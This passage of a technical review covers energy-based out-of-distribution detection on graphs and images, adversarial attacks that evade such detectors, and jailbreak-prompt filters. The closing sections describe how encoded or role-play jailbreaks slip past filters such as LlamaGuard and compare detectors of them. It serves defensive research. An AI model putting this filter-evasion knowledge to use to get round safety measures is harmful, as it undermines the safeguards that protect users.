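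A mismatch could be the whole explanation only if it was worse on PubMed than elsewhere, because the same fine-tuning lowered FPR95 for all three kinds of outlier on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation network. For altered structure on Cora, FPR95 fell from 88.74% to 67.73%.

Fine-tuning may instead have given slightly more than 5% of familiar papers very high energies. The threshold would then have to rise to accept 95% of familiar papers, letting in most outliers, even though most pairs of a familiar paper and an outlier would keep their order. That would fit the results for altered structure, where AUROC fell by less than a point while FPR95 rose by 13. Yang and colleagues' choice of epoch could contribute, since they kept the one with the lowest classification loss on validation data, which need not have the best energies.

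Averaging might shrink such a group of familiar papers with high energies, because most of their neighbours have lower energies. Yang and colleagues report that GNNSafe++ did better than GNNSafe on all three PubMed tests, with FPR95 falling from 44.64% to 34.43% for altered structure. But in the three-seed re-run, FPR95 hardly changed for altered structure (47.81% and 47.67%) and rose from 27.62% to 31.49% for altered features.

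Testing the fine-tuned network on new outliers made the same way as its training outliers would help distinguish these explanations. If it detected them well, a mismatch would be the likely cause.

### Later methods and the hinge

Several later methods keep the hinge loss but change the source of the outliers. GOLD generates them without outside data:

1. Train a generator to imitate the network's internal features for familiar nodes.
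2. Train the network and a small detector to separate the energies of familiar nodes from those of the generated features.
3. Train the generator on the updated features, and repeat.

GOLD combines the hinge with a logistic loss and a term that widens the gap between energies before and after they pass through the small detector. On Cora, FPR95 was 17.83% with all three terms and 73.54% without the hinge. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products often bought together, removing the hinge raised FPR95 only from 2.07% to 4.54%. Removing the gap-widening term raised FPR95 more on both datasets, to 96.84% on Cora and 74.85% on Amazon-Photo.

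Language models can also supply outliers. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers generated by a language model work about as well as the real ones used to train GNNSafe++. *Both Topology and Text Matter* (2026) uses a language model to obtain outliers and applies a two-margin loss, modelled on that of GNNSafe++, to the scores of existing detectors.

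Wang, Qiu and Huang's TIDE makes the hinge optional. Its main network uses both features and links, while one helper network uses only features and another uses only links. Training discourages the three networks from learning the same information and from keeping details that don't help predict the class. At test time, TIDE keeps only the main network and averages its energies as GNNSafe does. Adding outliers and the hinge lowered FPR95 from 20.09% to 19.34% on Cora, from 12.75% to 8.84% on PubMed and from 46.60% to 33.19% on Twitch.

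The GOLD and TIDE papers both print the hinge loss with its active and inactive regions swapped. The printed objectives maximise the squared distance by which a familiar node's energy is below its margin, so they have no effect on a node above the margin and keep pushing a node below it lower. Their code presumably uses the usual form.

Other work changes only the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation* (2025) extends averaging to graphs with several types of node, such as authors and papers. It spreads energies separately along each chosen type of path, then averages the results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes GeoEnergy, which scales the last layer's class weight vectors to equal length before computing energy. GeoEnergy leaves the length of each node's feature vector unchanged, so energies can still differ widely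 between nodes.

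## Deliberately altered images and jailbreak prompts

An adversary with a copy of the network can alter an image to get past an energy-based detector. Energy is a smooth function of the pixels, so the adversary can calculate how changing each pixel affects it. The earlier tests did not include outliers designed to evade detection. Users can similarly disguise harmful prompts to get past a language model's filters.

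### How small changes add up

A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255. Suppose an adversary can change each value by up to 8, and each change can lower the energy by 0.003. If every change lowers the energy, the total drop is about 9.2. The house number from earlier would go from −7.11 to about −16.3, well below the CIFAR-10 image at −11.19. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the energy by less than 0.2, so a detector can handle ordinary noise but still fail against deliberate changes.

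An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to change a model's output. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector. An attack on the classifier alters a familiar image to change its predicted class, and researchers then test whether the detector flags the altered image. An attack on the detector aims to change the detector's decision, for example by making an outlier pass as familiar.

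### When the attack targets the classifier

Energy is poorly suited to catching attacks on the classifier. For an image of class y, cross-entropy can be written as

loss = −f_y(x) − E(x)

An attack can raise this loss by lowering the true class's logit, lowering the energy, or both. Suppose it changes the cat photograph's logits from 5, 2 and 1 to 2, 9 and 1. The loss rises from 0.07 to 7.00 and the energy falls from −5.07 to −9.00, so the altered image looks more familiar than the original.

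Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found this effect in real networks. Images altered to cause any wrong prediction were very likely under the density that the classifier's energy defines. Beadini and Masi (2022) had found that this density rises with the strength of the attack, until the altered images look more probable than natural ones.

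A weaker attack can instead make the altered image look slightly less familiar than the original. If the attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes, the logits might be 3.4, 3.5 and 1, which give an energy of −4.19.

Gursoy and Mansard applied ten attacks to ImageNet photographs and measured how well detectors could tell the altered photographs from unaltered ones. Most of the attacks changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The table gives AUROC, with the energy score's results on natural outliers for comparison.

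| Network | Energy, natural outliers | Energy, altered images | Softmax confidence, altered images | TriScore, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.68 | 54.60 | 59.64 | 62.11 |
| RegNet | 92.09 | 70.29 | 61.40 | 72.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.70 | 59.57 | 58.43 | 63.11 |
| Swin-T | 77.27 | 59.40 | 59.99 | 65.91 |

Energy is only slightly better than chance on three of the four networks. TriScore, which combines energy computed from centred logits with two other signals, beats plain energy on all four, but by less than two points on RegNet.

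None of these attacks took the detector into account. TriScore failed when Gursoy and Mansard altered images specifically to evade it, and the same images often evaded plain energy, softmax confidence and the top logit too. Lorenz and colleagues studied 16 detectors that need no retraining and judged only two even partly robust. Both use Mahalanobis distance rather than energy.

### When the attack targets the detector

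The damage is much worse when the attack targets the detector itself. Chen and colleagues altered outliers so that each of eight existing detectors, and their own method, ATOM, would score them as familiar. They also tried a cruder attack without gradients, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each outlier, using effects such as blur or noise, and keeps the one scored as most familiar. The table shows FPR95 for some of the detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

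| Method | Unaltered outliers | Most familiar of 75 corruptions | Small chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.54 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 26.95 | 91.92 | 95.07 |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 |
| ATOM | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 |

Under attack, Outlier Exposure goes from accepting fewer than 4% of outliers to accepting nearly all of them. Its AUROC is 0.34%, so it almost always scores the altered outliers as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images.

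Chen and colleagues did not test energy fine-tuning, but it probably has the same weakness. The energy-bounded loss sets the energy at each training image without limiting how fast it changes nearby. An outlier could have energy well above m_out while a copy with invisible changes has energy far below it. Sharifi and colleagues' gradient penalty discourages steep changes, so it may make these attacks harder.

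Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran the main re-test of earlier defences in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). They attacked each detector directly, allowed pixel values to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and altered familiar images as well as outliers. Almost all the earlier methods did worse than chance. Some had looked robust because their designers had attacked only the classifier, allowed changes of just one step, or left the familiar images unaltered.

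### Training with altered outliers

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered examples. For half of each batch, ATOM searches for the small change that makes an outlier look most familiar to the network, then trains the network to recognise the altered copy as an outlier.

ATOM needs to train on both altered examples and hard outliers. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 for outliers with small, deliberately chosen changes was 20.55%, compared with about 44% when the training outliers were selected at random and about 99.9% when it trained without altered examples. Training on one kind of change doesn't always protect against others. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, ATOM accepted 38.72% of outliers with small chosen changes but 93.15% of those altered by the corruption attack.

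The same idea would fit the energy-bounded loss. When m_out is −5, an outlier with an energy of −4 has no penalty, but if an altered copy has an energy of −9, that copy's penalty is 16. Easy outliers would therefore start contributing to training again. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes a related method that uses adversarial training with two classes to learn an energy function that covers the familiar data.

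Altering only the outliers during training leaves familiar images vulnerable to attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional points. Altering the outliers drew the boundary tightly around the familiar points, so a small change could push a familiar point outside. Altering the familiar points moved the boundary further out, and altering both gave a compromise. The researchers concluded that making one group more robust can make the other less robust.

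*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) had already introduced ALOE, which trains on altered copies of both groups. But its scores still shifted drastically in the 2022 re-test, which allowed larger changes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method also alters both groups. It adds generated outliers but leaves them unaltered because altering them made training unstable. A later method, *HALO* (2025), trains against attacks on classification and detection together.

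Adversarial training often makes detection worse on unaltered images. In one outlier test in *RODEO* (2025), ordinary training gave an AUROC of 83.0% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 75.6% and raised the second to 37.8%, which is still below the 50% expected by chance.

### Treating altered familiar images as outliers

ALOE treats an altered image of a dog as still an image of a dog, so the detector should accept it. Other methods train the network to give such an image a high energy so the detector flags the tampering.

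*Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, adds a second output to the classifier to detect deliberately altered images. This output is a vector whose squared length serves as the energy, so the energy doesn't come from the logits. Training raises the energy for altered images and lowers it for unaltered ones, while the classifier learns its classes as usual.

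The method detected two kinds of altered CIFAR-10 image, even though the attacks still fooled the classifier. However, it rejected few natural outliers, including images from a tenth class left out of training. A likely reason is that training taught the second output to recognise signs of tampering, which an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object doesn't have.

*DEED* (2026) combines altered images with natural outliers. It trains one network to imitate the average predictions of several others, and raises the energy of a mixed set of "negative" examples. With its default settings, a batch of 128 images would contain 64 negatives:

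- 32 outliers from other image collections or random noise;
- 16 familiar images with small adversarial changes;
- 16 boundary cases, which are familiar images with slight changes of colour.

The paper advises against relying on random noise because it tends to shift the energies of familiar images and outliers together instead of widening the gap between them.

Training that raises the energy of nearly identical copies could make it easier for adversaries to get familiar images rejected. For a familiar image to stay at −10 while its altered copy rises to 8, the energy must change by 18 units over a difference of at most 4 steps per colour value, and adversaries exploit such steep changes.

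### A dead zone or a smooth loss

DEED applies a softplus loss to the negatives, log(1 + exp(m − E)), where E is the energy and m is the margin. This loss is a smooth version of the plain hinge, max(0, m − E), and has the same shape as VOS's logistic loss. The table compares how strongly the softplus, the plain hinge and the squared hinge push up an outlier's energy.

| Energy relative to the margin | Plain hinge | Squared hinge | Softplus |
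|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below | 1 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 below | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 above | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 above | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

With softplus, an altered image just above the margin still gets an upward push, which leaves more room for a slightly stronger attack.

The choice of loss can also affect the search for altered examples. If training searches for changes that increase a hinge loss, an outlier in the dead zone, where the loss is zero, gives no gradient, even when a nearby altered copy would have a positive loss. Softplus always gives a gradient, and so does searching on the energy itself, which DEED offers as an option.

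These are theoretical differences. The workshop paper compared hinge and softplus losses, but its abstract doesn't name a winner.

DEED also raises its margin gradually, from 0 to a final value between 6 and 10, so that the network can learn its classes first. The paper proves that a small average loss guarantees high energies for most negatives. With a margin of 8 and an average loss of 0.1, for example, at least 95% of the negatives have an energy of 6.15 or more.

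The guarantee doesn't cover familiar images, although the paper concludes that a rising margin widens the gap between the two groups. No term in DEED's loss directly lowers the energies of familiar images. Shifting every image's logits by the same amount could therefore nearly eliminate the softplus loss without improving the ranking, and DEED relies on weight decay to discourage this.

### Energy in a safe/unsafe prompt filter

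Many companies place a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the model's safety measures, for instance by encoding a request or presenting it as role-play. Filters can miss forms they haven't been trained on. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in an encoded form.

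AdaptiveGuard treats unfamiliar jailbreaks as outliers. It is GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It was trained on 19,138 ordinary prompts and on 17,176 jailbreaks that served as auxiliary outliers in the squared-hinge energy loss. When it detects an outlier, it updates itself on that prompt.

The detection test had 1,050 unfamiliar prompts, made by rewriting unsafe requests in ten jailbreak styles, and 954 familiar ones (314 safe and 640 unsafe). The best detector used Mahalanobis distance and caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks. Of the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks, which implies about 33 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 96.1%. Energy had a lower F1 at all three thresholds tested, even though the network had been trained with an energy loss.

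One likely reason is that the filter has only two logits. With two classes, the energy always lies within 0.69 of minus the top logit, so it adds almost no information beyond the top logit. A jailbreak that the filter confidently labels "unsafe" therefore has a low energy and looks familiar. For example, logits of −3 for safe and 6 for unsafe give an energy of −6.00, whether the prompt is an ordinary threat or a new kind of jailbreak. Most differences between prompts' internal features also don't affect the two logits.

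Two logits could still be enough in principle, since their difference can indicate the class and their common level can indicate familiarity. The energy loss trains that level on known jailbreaks, but it may not respond to new ones.

Mahalanobis distance uses features from the second-to-last layer, averaged over the whole prompt, while the energy score uses logits computed from the last layer's output at the final token (a word or part of a word). Some of the advantage of Mahalanobis distance may come from the features it uses rather than from the distance measure.

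### Learning only from safe prompts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, treat every harmful prompt as an outlier. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts. It uses three language models to turn each prompt into vectors, measures where those vectors lie relative to those of neighbouring prompts, and flags unusual patterns.

The table compares T3 with energy, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest safe prompts. It gives average AUROCs over six sets of toxic text and six sets of harmful requests and related prompts. It also includes PolyGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples. The T3 version shown is the one that did best on toxic text.

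| Method | Toxic text | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 56.3 | 51.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.2 | 32.1 |
| Nearest safe prompts | 80.8 | 45.1 |
| PolyGuard | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| T3 | 97.9 | 76.3 |

Energy was close to chance on all twelve sets, with AUROCs between 45.8% and 59.0%. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it would have to flag at least 92% of the safe ones. This is not very surprising, because training on safe prompts alone doesn't require a classifier's logits to respond to harm.

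T3 did far better than PolyGuard on toxic text, but PolyGuard had the higher average on harmful requests. An appendix gives T3's false-alarm rate as 1–5% on these sets, but the main tables show at least 15.8% on every set of harmful requests. Two of T3's four neighbour measures depend on which other prompts are in the test batch, so its results could change when harmful prompts arrive one at a time among ordinary traffic.

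Mahalanobis distance, the best score in AdaptiveGuard, did worse than chance on five of the six sets of harmful requests in T3's test. The two tests define outliers differently. In AdaptiveGuard's test, ordinary unsafe requests count as familiar, and many of the outliers are in code or another language, which makes them look unusual. In T3's test, a harmful request in plain English counts as an outlier, even though its wording may be more typical than that of many safe prompts.
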